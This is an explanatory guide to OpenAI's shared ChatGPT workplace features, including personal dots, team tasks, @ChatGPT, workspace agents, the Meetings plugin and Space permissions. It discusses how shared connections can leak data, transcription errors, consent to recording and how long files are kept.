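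Even a correct change may not reach the people who need it. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) imagined a supplier emailing an office manager that a contract will renew a month early. The manager's dot may flag the email to the manager, but not to the colleagues who planned to cancel part of the contract. Reynar's company sells a product that addresses this problem, so he has an interest in raising it, but the problem follows from OpenAI's own description of a dot as "an extension of you".

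A shared page solves part of the problem, because anyone who opens Ana's plan after she approves the change will see the new German date. But someone who read the plan on Tuesday has no reason to open it again on Thursday, so Ana would still need to tell the German sales team herself or approve a message from her dot.

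## Which agents act for one person, and which for the whole team?

If Ana leaves her job, her colleagues lose her dot, the agent that maintains the team's launch plan.

OpenAI has several products for group work. They differ mainly in whose account the agent uses to reach Slack, Google Drive or a customer database. That account limits what the agent can read and change.

| Agent | Who sets it up | Who can instruct it | What starts it | Where results appear | Whose connected account it uses |
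|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal dot | Its user | Its user | A task from its user, or its own research between conversations | ChatGPT or a chat app; on a page if its user asks | Its user's |
| Team task | The team, after an administrator has set up the connections | Authorised teammates | A schedule or a supported trigger | An approved Slack channel, in OpenAI's example | An approved company account |
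| @ChatGPT | An administrator | Coworkers in Slack or Microsoft Teams, but not Slack guests | A mention or a direct message | The same conversation | Company accounts, or the requester's own if the requester agrees |
| Workspace agent | Whoever builds it | Coworkers who have access to it | A request, a schedule or a Slack message | ChatGPT, Slack or a connected app | Accounts connected to the agent; OpenAI did not specify whose at launch |
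| Specialist dot | An organisation, in a pilot | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

### Teams and team tasks

A team in ChatGPT is a named group of coworkers, unrelated to Microsoft Teams or the old ChatGPT Team plan. Since 29 September, Enterprise customers have been able to add colleagues to a team once and then share pages, spaces and plugins with all of them.

A team doesn't do any work by itself. According to OpenAI, joining one doesn't share a member's personal chats or app connections, or override the organisation's access controls.

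Team tasks, which OpenAI released for Enterprise on the same day, handle work shared by a team. Each is a recurring job that ChatGPT runs on a schedule or when a supported trigger occurs. Authorised teammates can review the results and change the instructions. OpenAI's example is a weekly update, posted in an approved Slack channel, that lists a project's progress, blockers and next steps.

The task gets access to the project's information through a shared connection. An administrator sets up the connection to an approved tool using a company account. The team's owner then enables it for the team, so members don't each have to connect the same account. The company account's permissions determine what the task can read and do.

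Suppose Ana writes the instructions for a weekly update that draws on the company's project tracker, and then leaves. The update should still appear the following Friday, because the task doesn't use Ana's login. If the project moves to a new Slack channel, Ben can change the instructions.

Ana could have produced the same update with a scheduled task in her own ChatGPT account. Enterprise users can each have up to 15 active tasks at a time, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. But the update would have depended on her account and connections, and a colleague would probably have had to rebuild it after she left.

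A shared connection reduces dependence on one person but doesn't eliminate it. If an administrator set up the connection with an employee's own login, closing that login could stop every task that relies on it. A separate account that no employee uses for daily work is safer. For custom GPTs, the older shared assistants, OpenAI says that when an organisation removes a GPT's owner, ownership passes to a workspace owner, who can reassign it. When OpenAI announced team tasks, it promised that maintenance wouldn't depend on one person, but gave no comparable rule for who takes over.

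### What a shared connection reveals

The account that keeps the weekly update running can also give people information they couldn't otherwise see. For example, the company account might be able to open every folder in the project tracker, including one with supplier prices that only Ana and the finance manager may read. Ben can't open that folder, but if he is allowed to edit the team task, he could add "include the latest supplier prices" to its instructions, and the next update could post the prices in Slack.

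Everyone in the channel would then see the prices, including people who can't edit the task. Ben may not realise he has revealed anything, since he might assume that ChatGPT can see only what he can. The team owner therefore needs to check what the account can open and who reads the channel, as well as who belongs to the team.

The simplest precaution is to give the company account access only to what the update needs. An account limited to one project can't reveal another project's prices, whatever someone writes in the instructions. This takes more administration because a second team may need its own account.

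The opposite problem, too little access, is less serious but probably more common. If the company account can't open a folder that Ana uses every day, the update will leave out whatever is in it. Readers may assume the update is complete, so it's worth listing its sources at the bottom.

Websites made with ChatGPT Sites work differently. An Enterprise member can build a private site, such as a dashboard, that draws on connected apps. Each visitor approves read-only access to their own accounts, so the site can't show them anything from those apps that they weren't already allowed to see. OpenAI says the site can use that access only while the visitor is there, and that background tasks can't reuse it. A weekly update has to run when nobody is present, so it needs its own account.

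### @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams

@ChatGPT is an assistant that an organisation installs in Slack or Microsoft Teams. Coworkers mention it in a channel or message it directly, and it answers there. An administrator writes its general instructions and connects it to company tools. OpenAI released it for Enterprise together with team tasks, which suit recurring work, while @ChatGPT suits questions that come up during a discussion.

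The assistant runs through a service account, which is set up for the assistant rather than a person. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* explains that the assistant can't necessarily open a document just because the requester can. Because its account is separate, the assistant may also be able to open a document that the requester can't. Everyone in a shared conversation can see its replies, so a question in a channel can spread restricted information, just as a badly worded team task can.

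Some requests need a person's own apps. If Ana asks @ChatGPT to check her calendar, it can request access, and in Slack she may be able to grant it for seven days. Her approval doesn't let Ben use her calendar through the assistant, but the answer about her calendar still appears in the channel, where he can read it. When several people are in a conversation, @ChatGPT may also ask Ana to confirm that a task is for her.

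Sending @ChatGPT a direct message in Slack doesn't switch it to the user's own ChatGPT account. It's easy to assume otherwise because users can also message a personal dot in Slack. Unlike Ana's dot, @ChatGPT had no memory at launch, and it doesn't use her custom instructions or chat history, so she has to include the background in her request.

The assistant doesn't respond to Slack guests or work in Slack Connect channels, which companies use to talk to one another. A design agency that joins the launch channel as a guest can read the assistant's answers but can't ask it anything. Administrators can choose the Slack channels where people may start conversations with @ChatGPT, but OpenAI says this restriction doesn't cover direct messages.

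### Workspace agents

Workspace agents are older than the other shared products. An employee describes a job the team does often, and ChatGPT helps turn the description into an agent with defined steps and connected tools. Coworkers can then use the same agent in ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a preview on 22 April for the Business, Enterprise, Edu and Teachers plans. The agents became generally available in Business, Enterprise and Edu on 21 May. OpenAI planned to start charging credits for them on 6 July, two months later than it first announced.

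OpenAI's accounting department uses an agent for parts of the month-end close, including preparing journal entries and reconciling balance sheets. The agent also produces working papers with the underlying figures so that someone can check them. Another OpenAI agent answers employees' questions in Slack and can file a ticket when it finds a new problem.

People who aren't programmers can build agents. At Rippling, a software company, a sales consultant built one that researches customers, summarises calls and posts briefings in Slack. A Rippling manager said it replaced work that had taken sales representatives five or six hours a week. OpenAI published this testimonial to promote the product, so it is better evidence of what a non-programmer can build than of how much time a typical team would save.

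The builder chooses which tools and data the agent can use, and can require it to ask permission before sending an email or editing a spreadsheet. Administrators decide who may build, use and share agents, and can suspend an agent. The builder can share the agent privately, by link, or in a directory for the whole workspace.

Neither OpenAI's launch announcement nor the matching release notes for Business make clear whose login an agent uses when a coworker runs it. Both describe agents that use connected apps, and the release notes give Google Drive as an example. If the agent used its builder's login, sharing it would give everyone who ran it the builder's access to those apps. If it used each coworker's login, two people could ask the same question and get different answers. A team should find out which applies before putting an agent in the directory.

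### Specialist dots

Organisations may eventually have their own dots alongside personal ones. When OpenAI introduced dots, it also presented "specialist dots for your organization" and a plan to bring them to Microsoft Agent 365. Judging by the name, each would do a particular job, such as handling invoices, rather than serve a particular employee. Specialist dots are still in a pilot. When OpenAI widened access to dots on 2 December, it described the generally available ones as "personal assistants".

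Agent 365 is a Microsoft platform where companies can monitor agents from Microsoft and other suppliers. Microsoft (2026) reported that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents there since May, which raised questions including who owns each one. The figure doesn't show how many of these agents do useful work. But it does explain why a company might want a register before it adds specialist dots, because an agent that belongs to no particular employee can easily keep running after everyone has forgotten what it is for.

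Specialist dots also differ from extra personal dots. *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on launch day that users would soon be able to control more than one dot. A second personal dot would still be Ana's, so it wouldn't solve the problem of what happens when she leaves.

### Custom GPTs give way to plugins

Many teams' first shared AI tool was a custom GPT. Scheduled tasks don't support GPTs, so a GPT couldn't produce a Friday report as a team task can.

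OpenAI is retiring GPTs in stages. It planned to let Enterprise customers start converting them into plugins on 22 September, and on 26 October it disabled the creation of new ones in the affected workspaces. Workspaces under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, are exempt. OpenAI is due to retire GPTs in Enterprise on 11 December 2026, or on 11 February 2027 for customers with an approved deferral, but it has warned that the dates may change. Edu customers have to follow the notices in their own workspaces.

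Personal accounts can't create new GPTs either, although people can still use existing ones, according to OpenAI.

A GPT's creator or an administrator can convert it to a plugin, and the original then becomes read-only. OpenAI notes that only a workspace owner can retrieve the full list of an organisation's GPTs, so converting them all takes more planning. The team should also test the new plugin from a colleague's account. Sharing a plugin and granting access to an app connection are separate settings, so a colleague may receive the instructions without the data they depend on.

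In April, OpenAI called workspace agents "an evolution of GPTs" and said it would soon be easy to convert GPTs into them. By September, it was sending GPT owners to plugins instead. A plugin packages instructions and connections, but something else, such as a conversation with ChatGPT, has to carry out the work. OpenAI seems to be separating a team's know-how from the agent that applies it.

Workspace agents still have a distinct role on the Business and Edu plans, because OpenAI released team tasks and @ChatGPT only for Enterprise. A small company on the Business plan that wants a shared weekly report can build a workspace agent and schedule it. OpenAI gives a similar example, an agent that collects data every Friday and shares a report with charts.

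In Enterprise, the products overlap. A new team would probably find a team task simpler for a weekly update, but a workspace agent makes more sense for a long procedure that several departments use, such as the month-end close. Workspace agents also have memory, which @ChatGPT lacked at launch.

In mid-November, OpenAI's help index still included a guide to installing workspace agents in Slack, alongside articles on teams, team tasks and @ChatGPT. It listed no notice that workspace agents would be retired. OpenAI replaced group chats and GPTs quickly, so a company that builds an important process on a workspace agent should keep a written copy of the agent's instructions elsewhere.

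### When two dots have different goals

Dots that serve different people can work on the same shared page. Suppose Ana works in marketing and has paid for advertisements for 14 April. She tells her dot to keep the launch plan in line with the campaign. Ben runs production and tells his dot to keep the plan realistic. When a supplier reports a delay, Ben's dot proposes moving the launch to 5 May, and Ben approves. Ana's dot then finds that the plan no longer matches the campaign and proposes restoring the 14 April launch date, and Ana approves.

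Each dot has understood and followed its user's instructions and obtained approval, and both users may edit the page. The plan shows whichever date someone approved last, until the other dot checks it again. If Ana and Ben had let their dots edit without asking, the date could have kept changing back and forth before either noticed.

Letting only Ana's dot maintain the plan worked when the problem was that the two dots might read the same Slack thread differently. Here it would settle the disagreement in Ana's favour, because her dot would keep the page in line with the advertising campaign and Ben would have to object each time.

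OpenAI's launch notes on Pages, dots and teams contain no rule for conflicting edits by different people's dots. They don't give the page's owner priority over other editors' dots, or require a dot to stop before reversing a change that a coworker approved. OpenAI's November help index lists an FAQ on what a dot can access and when it needs approval, but no article on conflicts between dots. That approval comes from the dot's own user, not from the coworker whose change would be reversed.

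In a busy Slack conversation, @ChatGPT may ask whether a task is for the person whose apps it would use. This is the closest thing to a rule for handling conflicting instructions, but the answer only shows who is giving the instruction. It doesn't settle whose instruction should prevail when two people disagree. OpenAI could hardly decide that for every company, and in most workplaces a manager decides or the two people talk.

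A team task can make the disagreement visible by comparing the plan with the production schedule every morning and posting any difference in the launch channel, without changing the page. The task's instructions aren't neutral, since someone has to write them, and Ana could change them to favour the campaign. But other authorised teammates can review those instructions, while what Ana has told her dot is private.

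For dates and budgets, the team could agree that dots can only comment and that one named person edits the text. Ben's dot would then comment that the supplier expects a delay until 5 May, and Ana's would add that the advertisements run on 14 April. The person in charge of the launch would see both facts before choosing a date.

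## How does the Meetings plugin turn a call into shared notes?

In the launch example, nobody had written down that the delay affected only Germany, so Ana's dot didn't have that information. Teams settle many details like this aloud. The Meetings plugin writes down some of what people say in a call, so that ChatGPT and coworkers can use it later.

### From the call to a page

The plugin runs in ChatGPT's new desktop app for Mac. MeetGeek, which sells a competing note-taker, describes the steps in its guide *ChatGPT Meeting Notes*. The app can detect a call or remind the user about a meeting in their calendar. The user asks everyone for permission and clicks "Take notes". The app then captures sound from the Mac's microphone and system audio, which carries the other callers' voices. It can also take notes on an in-person conversation. A session can last up to four hours.

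The Meetings plugin uses the sound from the user's own Mac instead of sending a bot to join the call. Many other note-takers send a bot, which appears in the list of attendees.

Call detection is useful because many meetings never appear in a calendar. MeetGeek cites a 2025 Microsoft report that found more than half of meetings in Microsoft 365 were ad hoc calls. The user still has to click the button, so they get no notes if they forget.

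After the call, ChatGPT creates a private page in Space with a summary and suggested action items. The user can correct the page and then share it like any other. The action items are worth checking before sharing, since a colleague who sees their name beside a task may assume the group agreed on it.

OpenAI suggests asking ChatGPT to use the notes to update a project plan or draft a follow-up. After a call with a supplier, for example, Ana could ask which lines of the launch plan no longer match what the supplier said, then approve changes to the plan one by one. She could also hand an action item to her dot. Because the notes stay in Space, she can ask what the supplier promised in earlier calls.

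A mistake is harder to notice once it has moved from the notes into a plan, because someone who reads "5 May" in a timeline has no reason to suspect that the date came from a misheard remark. MeetGeek recommends a prompt that tells the AI to list a proposal as a decision only if someone confirmed it, and to write "not mentioned" when a task has no owner or deadline. MeetGeek wrote the prompt for full transcripts, and it would help less with finished notes, which may already leave out who agreed to what.

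### One meeting, several summaries

OpenAI calls the summaries "personalized", but its launch note doesn't explain what ChatGPT uses to personalise them. If Ana and Ben both run the plugin during the same call, they may get different notes: Ana's might focus on the advertising campaign and Ben's on packaging. Each could be accurate and still leave out something the other considers essential.

This is convenient for private notes, since a designer doesn't need four paragraphs about shipping costs. But people who disagree about a decision need to be able to consult the same minutes.

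A team that wants one record should choose one person to run the plugin and share the page. The others can correct that page instead of circulating their own versions. The role should rotate, or at least go to someone with no special stake in the outcome, since the notes may emphasize whatever matters to their owner. For an important decision, it's safer to read the wording aloud before the call ends and copy it into the page by hand.

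Personal summaries can still exist alongside the shared one, as long as everyone updates the team's plan only from the shared page.

### What remains after the call

OpenAI deletes the audio once the notes are ready. According to MeetGeek, colleagues who receive a shared page can see the notes but not the transcript, which implies that the plugin makes one. Neither MeetGeek nor OpenAI's launch note explains whether the note-taker can open the transcript later or how long OpenAI keeps it.

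OpenAI is more specific about ChatGPT Record, its older tool for transcribing and summarising meetings. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Record* says that the transcript stays with the notes and follows the same retention settings as other conversations. If the user deletes the conversation, OpenAI removes the transcript and notes within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. ITPro's *Latest ChatGPT update lets users record meetings and connect to tools* reported the same distinction between audio and transcripts when Record launched in 2025. The Meetings plugin may follow the same rules, but a team that handles confidential calls should confirm this first.

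Deleting the audio prevents anyone from stealing it later and learning more than the words reveal, such as who sounded angry or ill. It also leaves a company with less material to search if it faces a lawsuit.

Without a recording, nobody can settle a dispute by listening again. Suppose the supplier offers to deliver fifteen thousand boxes by April, but the notes give the number as fifty thousand. Ben remembers fifteen and Ana isn't sure. A transcript would help only if ChatGPT transcribed the number correctly and then summarised it wrongly, because a transcription error would appear in both the transcript and the notes.

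Ana and Ben would have to ask the supplier, who may also misremember or may prefer the larger order. Sending the notes to everyone on the day of the call reduces this risk, because people can still correct them from memory. If the exact words matter legally or financially, the team needs a written confirmation or a separate recording made with everyone's agreement.

Enterprise and Edu customers can retrieve Record's notes and transcripts through the Compliance API, an interface for archiving and auditing what employees do in ChatGPT. However, OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode* says that the API's coverage of recordings excludes past meetings that users import into ChatGPT Meetings. A bank that has to archive its staff's conversations would therefore need another way to capture those imported notes.

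### How accurate are the notes?

OpenAI warns that ChatGPT may make mistakes in Record's transcripts and that Record works best in English. It gives a similar warning about uploaded audio files. Its launch note for the Meetings plugin contains no error rate.

Errors can enter at two stages. The software may mishear the speech, and the language model may then misrepresent what the transcript contains.

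For the first stage, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi, Mei and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcriptions contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these inventions harmful, for example because they added violence or false claims about someone. Recordings with longer silences led to more invented text.

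The researchers ran those tests in 2023, so the rate probably doesn't describe the models OpenAI uses now. The test recordings also weren't business calls. An invented sentence can look as fluent as a real one, though, so a reader can't find it by looking for garbled text.

For the second stage, MeetGeek points to *Lost in the Middle* (2024), which found that language models sometimes missed information in the middle of long inputs. A decision made forty minutes into a ninety-minute call would be near the middle of the transcript. MeetGeek acknowledges that the study didn't test today's ChatGPT models, and it has a commercial reason to mention weaknesses in ChatGPT. Still, checking important decisions against the transcript takes little time when one is available.

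Neither study measured how often a meeting summary gets a decision, an owner or a deadline wrong, which is what a team most needs to know. A team could estimate this by recording five ordinary meetings in Zoom, with everyone's permission, while the plugin takes notes, and then comparing the notes with the recordings. Five meetings wouldn't give a precise error rate, but they would show whether the notes regularly confuse suggestions with decisions.

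Record can distinguish several speakers in a transcript, but it labels someone "Speaker 1" when it can't identify them. Users can rename the speakers afterwards. If several people share one Mac in a conference room, it would be sensible to say names aloud when assigning tasks.

### Who can use the plugin, and what others can use

MeetGeek reported that the plugin was still a beta for Pro and Business users on a Mac in late November. There was no Windows version. Business workspaces must have both Space and Meetings enabled. In September, OpenAI promised the plugin to Enterprise customers "soon", but its Enterprise release notes through 26 October contain no announcement of it. Plus users received Space in November without the plugin.

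People who can't use it have three other ways to get meeting notes from ChatGPT.

| Method | Where it works | Plans | What the user can check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings plugin | New ChatGPT desktop app for Mac | Pro and Business, in beta | The notes; access to the transcript is unclear |
| ChatGPT Record | ChatGPT macOS app | Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu | The notes and the transcript |
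| Audio upload | A ChatGPT conversation | Paid plans, with some variation | The notes, the transcript and the user's own audio file |
| Pasted or uploaded transcript | Any ChatGPT conversation, including in a browser | All plans, including Free | The transcript, and a recording if the user has one |

ChatGPT Record looks similar to the plugin, but OpenAI maintains separate help articles for the two. Record launched in 2025 for Team subscribers. It reached Plus a month later, with a limit of 120 minutes per session, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Plus Gets Record Mode on Mac for Meeting Transcription* (2025). OpenAI has since raised the limit to four hours.

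The Meetings plugin puts notes on a page in Space that coworkers can edit, while Record usually puts them in the user's chat history as a canvas, an editable document beside a conversation. Record users can ask ChatGPT to turn the notes into a plan or an email, but they have to do more to add them to the team's shared material.

Record has some advantages for now. It works on Plus, keeps a transcript the user can consult, and can join Google Meet calls automatically if the user has connected Google Calendar. The user has to start it manually for Zoom, Teams and Webex. It is also available in Enterprise and Edu workspaces once an owner switches it on.

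Since 6 October, paid subscribers have been able to upload an existing audio recording and ask for a transcript or summary. OpenAI's examples are a meeting, an interview and a lecture. But MeetGeek reported in November that GPT-6 Instant, the quick model in ordinary chats, could transcribe clips of at most six minutes. That's far too short for most meetings, so users should check the current limit before relying on this feature.

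For a team on Windows, a transcript from Zoom, Teams or Google Meet is the simplest option. Someone has to download it and give it to ChatGPT after every call, which is tedious with several meetings a day, but the team keeps the transcript and can compare the summary with it. A member who has Space can turn the summary into a page.

### Rival note-takers

The note-taking app Granola works most like the Meetings plugin. It also uses the computer's audio, sends no bot to the call and keeps notes private unless the user shares them. Granola's *The AI notepad for back-to-back meetings* lists versions for macOS, Windows, iOS and Android, so a team with mixed computers can use one tool, but it would have to bring the notes into ChatGPT.

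Google Meet gives the organisation more control than OpenAI's plugin does. Administrators decide whether people may use Gemini's note-taking and how Meet shares the notes by default. If the organiser has note-taking enabled, anyone in the meeting can start it. Meet suits a team that wants one common record, because the company can set the sharing rule in advance. With OpenAI's plugin, each page starts private and the note-taker has to remember to share it.

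Anthropic took a different approach in November with Claude Meetings. It joins the call as a visible participant and works on tasks while people are still talking, as Owen (2026) explains in *What Claude Meetings means for your team's plan*. At launch it was a beta for Team and Enterprise customers and worked only with Google Meet. It won't join a call that includes people from outside the organisation unless an administrator has authorised it, and it leaves if an outside guest arrives.

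A notetaker that joins a call as a visible participant lets everyone see that software is listening, though it can be irritating, especially when several people each bring one. OpenAI's plugin gives the other callers no such signal, so they depend on the user to tell them.

### Consent to recording

The app reminds the user to get consent, but MeetGeek notes that only the user can see the reminder. A supplier on the call may not know that ChatGPT is taking notes. OpenAI's guidance for Record makes the user responsible for following the law, which can depend on where each participant is.

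Federal law in the United States generally lets people record a call they take part in, because only one participant has to consent and that can be the person recording. But several states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation.

A video call can cross those borders. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied California's rule to a brokerage whose Atlanta office had recorded calls with Californian clients without telling them, even though Georgia's law required only one person's consent. A team in a one-party state therefore can't assume that its own state's rule covers every call.

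Deleting the audio afterwards doesn't remove the duty to ask, because the app has already captured the conversation by then.

A lawsuit against Otter.ai, which makes a popular meeting assistant, concerns the same problem. In August 2025, Justin Brewer filed a proposed class action in federal court in California after joining a call that Otter's software transcribed. The complaint alleges that Otter doesn't ask all participants for permission by default and uses their conversations to improve its AI. It presents only Brewer's side, but it shows why a visible bot may not be enough, since someone can notice an assistant in the list of attendees without agreeing to what its maker does with their words.

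OpenAI doesn't train its models on audio from Record, but it may train them on transcripts and notes from Plus and Pro users who have left "Improve the model for everyone" switched on. By default, it doesn't train on content from Business, Enterprise and Edu workspaces. A freelancer who uses a Pro plan to take notes on a client's call should check this setting first, because the client has no way to check it.

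Asking everyone for permission to take notes with ChatGPT is the simplest policy, even where the law doesn't require it. The organiser can mention the notes in the invitation, then ask again when the call starts and as latecomers join, since some people won't have read the invitation. It helps to explain that ChatGPT will listen, that OpenAI deletes the audio afterwards, and who will receive the notes. If someone objects, a colleague can take notes by hand and type them into a page.

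## Who can see, change and keep what is put in a space?

When Ana shares a page of meeting notes, her chats and her ChatGPT memory stay private. But people who read the page can see whatever ChatGPT has added to it, including material from files they can't open.

### How the permissions fit together

What people can learn from a space depends on three groups of settings, which different people control.

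| Setting | Who controls it | What it decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a page, file or whole space | The person sharing it, within the organisation's rules | Who can view or edit the contents | Where the contents came from |
| App connections | Each user, within the permissions of their own account | What that user's ChatGPT or dot can read or change in Slack, Google Drive and so on | Who reads what ChatGPT writes afterwards |
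| Workspace settings | Administrators | Whether members may share, and which apps and plugins they may use | What members put on the pages they share |

Someone with viewing rights can't change a page, but can still copy from it. In Library, which Space replaced, people can bring files shared with them into their own ChatGPT conversations.

Sharing a whole space saves Ana from inviting people page by page, but anyone who adds a file has to remember who else can open the space. A colleague from sales who joined in March to comment on a press release may still have access in June, when Ben uploads the supplier contracts.

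Rights in a space don't carry over to connected apps. If a page links to a file in Google Drive, Ben needs Google's permission to open the file, even if he can edit the page. His ChatGPT has the same limit, because it uses his account. (Team tasks and @ChatGPT can use a company account instead, whose permissions may be wider than his.)

Chats are private until someone shares a link to one. OpenAI notes that in managed workspaces such a link can include messages added after sharing, whereas a link from a personal account shows only the chat as it was when shared. If Ana shares the chat behind her budget on Monday and asks about salaries in the same chat on Tuesday, her colleagues may be able to read the answer. She can avoid this by starting a new chat for the second question.

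### An illustrative example: the salary file

In this invented example, Ana is preparing a budget on a page that Ben can read. The personnel department has given Ana, but not Ben, access to a salary file in Google Drive. Ana asks ChatGPT to add a section on staffing costs. It reads the file and writes that the three people working on packaging earn $60,000 on average.

| Step | Rule that held | What Ben can learn |
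|---|---|---|
| The personnel department shares the file with Ana | Google Drive opens the file only for people with permission | Nothing |
| Ana's ChatGPT reads the file | ChatGPT can read only what Ana's connected account can | Nothing |
| ChatGPT adds the average to the page | Ana has the right to edit the page | The average, as soon as he looks |
| Ben opens the page | Ana has given Ben the right to view it | The average |
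| Ben tries to open the salary file | Google Drive refuses | The average, and whatever he can work out from it |

Ben learned something that the personnel department meant to keep from him, even though every rule was followed. Google's restriction applies to the file, so once ChatGPT copies a figure from the file onto the page, anyone on the page's list of readers can see it.

A summary can also let people work out details it leaves out. The average implies that the three salaries total $180,000. If Ben is one of the three and earns $52,000, and another has told him she earns $58,000, he can calculate that the third person earns $70,000.

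The same leak was possible before Spaces, because Ana could have copied the figure into a Google Doc. But she would have known she was copying a salary. In the space, she asked for a section on staffing costs and may not have expected it to draw on the salary file.

If she has told her dot to keep the budget complete, it could find the file and draft the same section even while she is away from her desk. Her approval would help only if she considers who reads the page as well as whether the number is correct. A page that updates automatically carries a similar risk if someone later adds a salary column to the spreadsheet it draws from.

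### Safeguards against this kind of leak

OpenAI warns in its launch notes that viewers can see whatever is on a page, but this only reminds the author and doesn't block anything. OpenAI's automated review of dots covers actions that could share information, so it might stop Ana's dot. However, the launch notes don't describe any check that a page's readers are allowed to open the source.

The strongest documented protection stops ChatGPT from accessing a file at all. On 16 October, OpenAI introduced content controls for Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook email in some Enterprise workspaces. For example, administrators can limit which shared drives ChatGPT can use, or exclude emails with certain sensitivity labels (tags such as "confidential" that an organisation attaches to its material). OpenAI also lists a guide to excluding labelled files in SharePoint.

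If the personnel department kept salaries in a blocked drive, Ana's ChatGPT couldn't read them there, even though she could. That would prevent the accident, but it would also stop ChatGPT from reading the file there for legitimate work, and Ana could still upload a copy herself.

For recurring work, members can also share the instructions instead of the result. According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, a shared scheduled task includes its title, instructions and schedule, but not the creator's earlier results, memories or app logins. Each colleague who schedules it gets a separate copy. If the task summarises staffing costs from Google Drive, Ben's copy would use his own connection and couldn't open the salary file. He and Ana would get different reports, which keeps the salaries private but is inconvenient for a team that wants one budget.

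For a single budget, Ana would do better to work out staffing costs on a page only she can open. She can then copy one company-wide total onto the shared page, where it reveals little about any individual.

### Who owns a file, and what happens when people leave

Ownership matters most when someone leaves a project. Under Library's ownership rule, if Ana removes Ben from her shared folder, she keeps any file he uploaded to it. OpenAI still records Ben as the uploader, so the team can trace the file's origin, but Ben can't use that record to retrieve the file. Contributors who want to keep access to their files need to store the originals somewhere else.

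The rule makes sense for a company because a departing employee can't remove the project's files by leaving the folder. It works less well for freelancers, who might upload a design before the client has paid for it.

OpenAI's launch notes for Space don't repeat the rule or explain who takes over a space when its creator's account closes. Before a team puts sensitive records in Space, Digital Matters recommends finding out what happens to pages when staff leave. Until the team knows, it's safer for a manager to create the space than for an intern on a three-month contract.

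If an Enterprise or Edu organisation has verified its email domain, some new members have to move their personal ChatGPT workspace into the organisation's or deactivate it. Since 23 October, OpenAI has given them seven days to prepare, during which they can export their conversations. Anyone who has mixed personal and work conversations in one account may want to separate them during that week.

OpenAI's guidance conflicts on whether Business customers can export their data. In one version of its article on data and sharing, OpenAI rules out any export from a Business workspace, but in another it tells members to contact their workspace owner for an export. A company that may want to leave should test whether it can export its data while it is still a customer.

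### What happens when an administrator switches sharing off

According to OpenAI, switching off Library sharing prevents new shares and changes to permissions, but members can still open existing shared content.

Space may work the same way, since it replaced Library, but this isn't clear from its launch notes. An administrator can find out by sharing a harmless page with a test account, turning off sharing, and checking whether the account can still open the page.

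The difference matters in an emergency. If Ana discovers the salary figure on Thursday and an administrator switches off sharing for the whole company, that might disrupt everyone's work without removing Ben's access. Ana should delete the figure and then check who can read the page, though neither step erases what Ben has already read or copied.

### Does OpenAI train its models on shared pages?

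Whether OpenAI can use files for training depends on the plan, as it does for meeting notes. On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting also covers uploaded files, according to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*. OpenAI excludes managed workspaces from training by default.

Staff can easily use the wrong account, because Spaces are available on both personal and company plans. Digital Matters advises associations to check that staff are in a Business or Enterprise workspace, not a personal Pro account, before they add members' records. The advice against using Pro for this now applies to Plus as well.

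It is harder to tell whether OpenAI can train on a page shared by people on different kinds of plan. Suppose Ana has a Business account and a consultant has Pro with the training setting on. OpenAI could apply the rule for the account that owns the page, or treat each person's contributions under their own plan. It doesn't say which in its launch notes for Space. OpenAI covers how training settings apply to shared content in a separate help article, *ChatGPT Space: sharing, data, and controls*, and Ana should read the current version before inviting the consultant.

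She also needs to know whether such sharing is possible. Only members of a managed workspace can open chat links created in it. For spaces, OpenAI's launch notes refer to the organisation's settings.

Even if OpenAI excluded the shared page from training, the consultant could download a file from it and upload the file to a personal chat, where the Pro setting would apply. Ana could ask the consultant to switch the setting off, but she couldn't check that they had. Giving the consultant a seat in the Business workspace costs $25 a month and puts their work there under the company's terms.

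### Retention and deletion

OpenAI's detailed rules for keeping files also originated with Library. A deleted file disappears from the main view at once, but the user may be able to restore it from a "Recently deleted" folder. OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons and for chats it has already separated from the user's identity.

Deleting a chat doesn't delete a file that ChatGPT has saved separately. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, ChatGPT on a Mac may save a chat's attachments to Library or Space. If Ana attached the salary file to a question, deleting the chat might leave the whole file behind.

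Companies have the opposite worry, that a file will disappear too early. In Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces, the organisation's retention policy decides how long Library files last, and using a file doesn't extend that time. Under a 90-day policy, a packaging contract that Ben uploaded on 1 February would expire on 2 May, three days before his team's German launch, even if he opened it every morning. Before keeping its only copy of a plan in a Space, a team may want to ask whether pages there expire in the same way.

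Removing information completely takes several steps, because each copy has its own controls. OpenAI says disconnecting an app doesn't delete the chats, saved files or memories that contain information from it. Ana would have to remove the salary figure from the page, the chat, any saved file and her ChatGPT memory. She can't remove it from Ben's chats or from a presentation he has exported.

### What ChatGPT and dots remember

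Memory is personal. It can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in Library and content from connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. The sources vary by plan and region, and ChatGPT doesn't retain every detail.

Ana's ChatGPT could therefore retain information about salaries after she has forgotten asking. Ben's ChatGPT can't look up that information. The risk is that it reappears in a later answer that Ana puts on another shared page.

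When a user uses a connected app, ChatGPT may also send the app relevant parts of the conversation and, where permitted, relevant memories. The app's provider then handles that information under its own privacy policy. OpenAI prevents ChatGPT from creating new memories from some sensitive sources and app calls, but it doesn't mention salary files in its general guidance or explain there how ChatGPT would recognise one.

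Because a dot builds on its user's ChatGPT memory, it may hold more about that person's work than any single chat does. OpenAI's *Dots privacy, security, and safety FAQs* cover what a dot can access and how it uses and protects information. Before giving a dot access to personnel records, a user should check them for how long the dot keeps what it learns and whether deleting the dot also deletes everything on its cloud computer. Disconnecting the app only stops future access.

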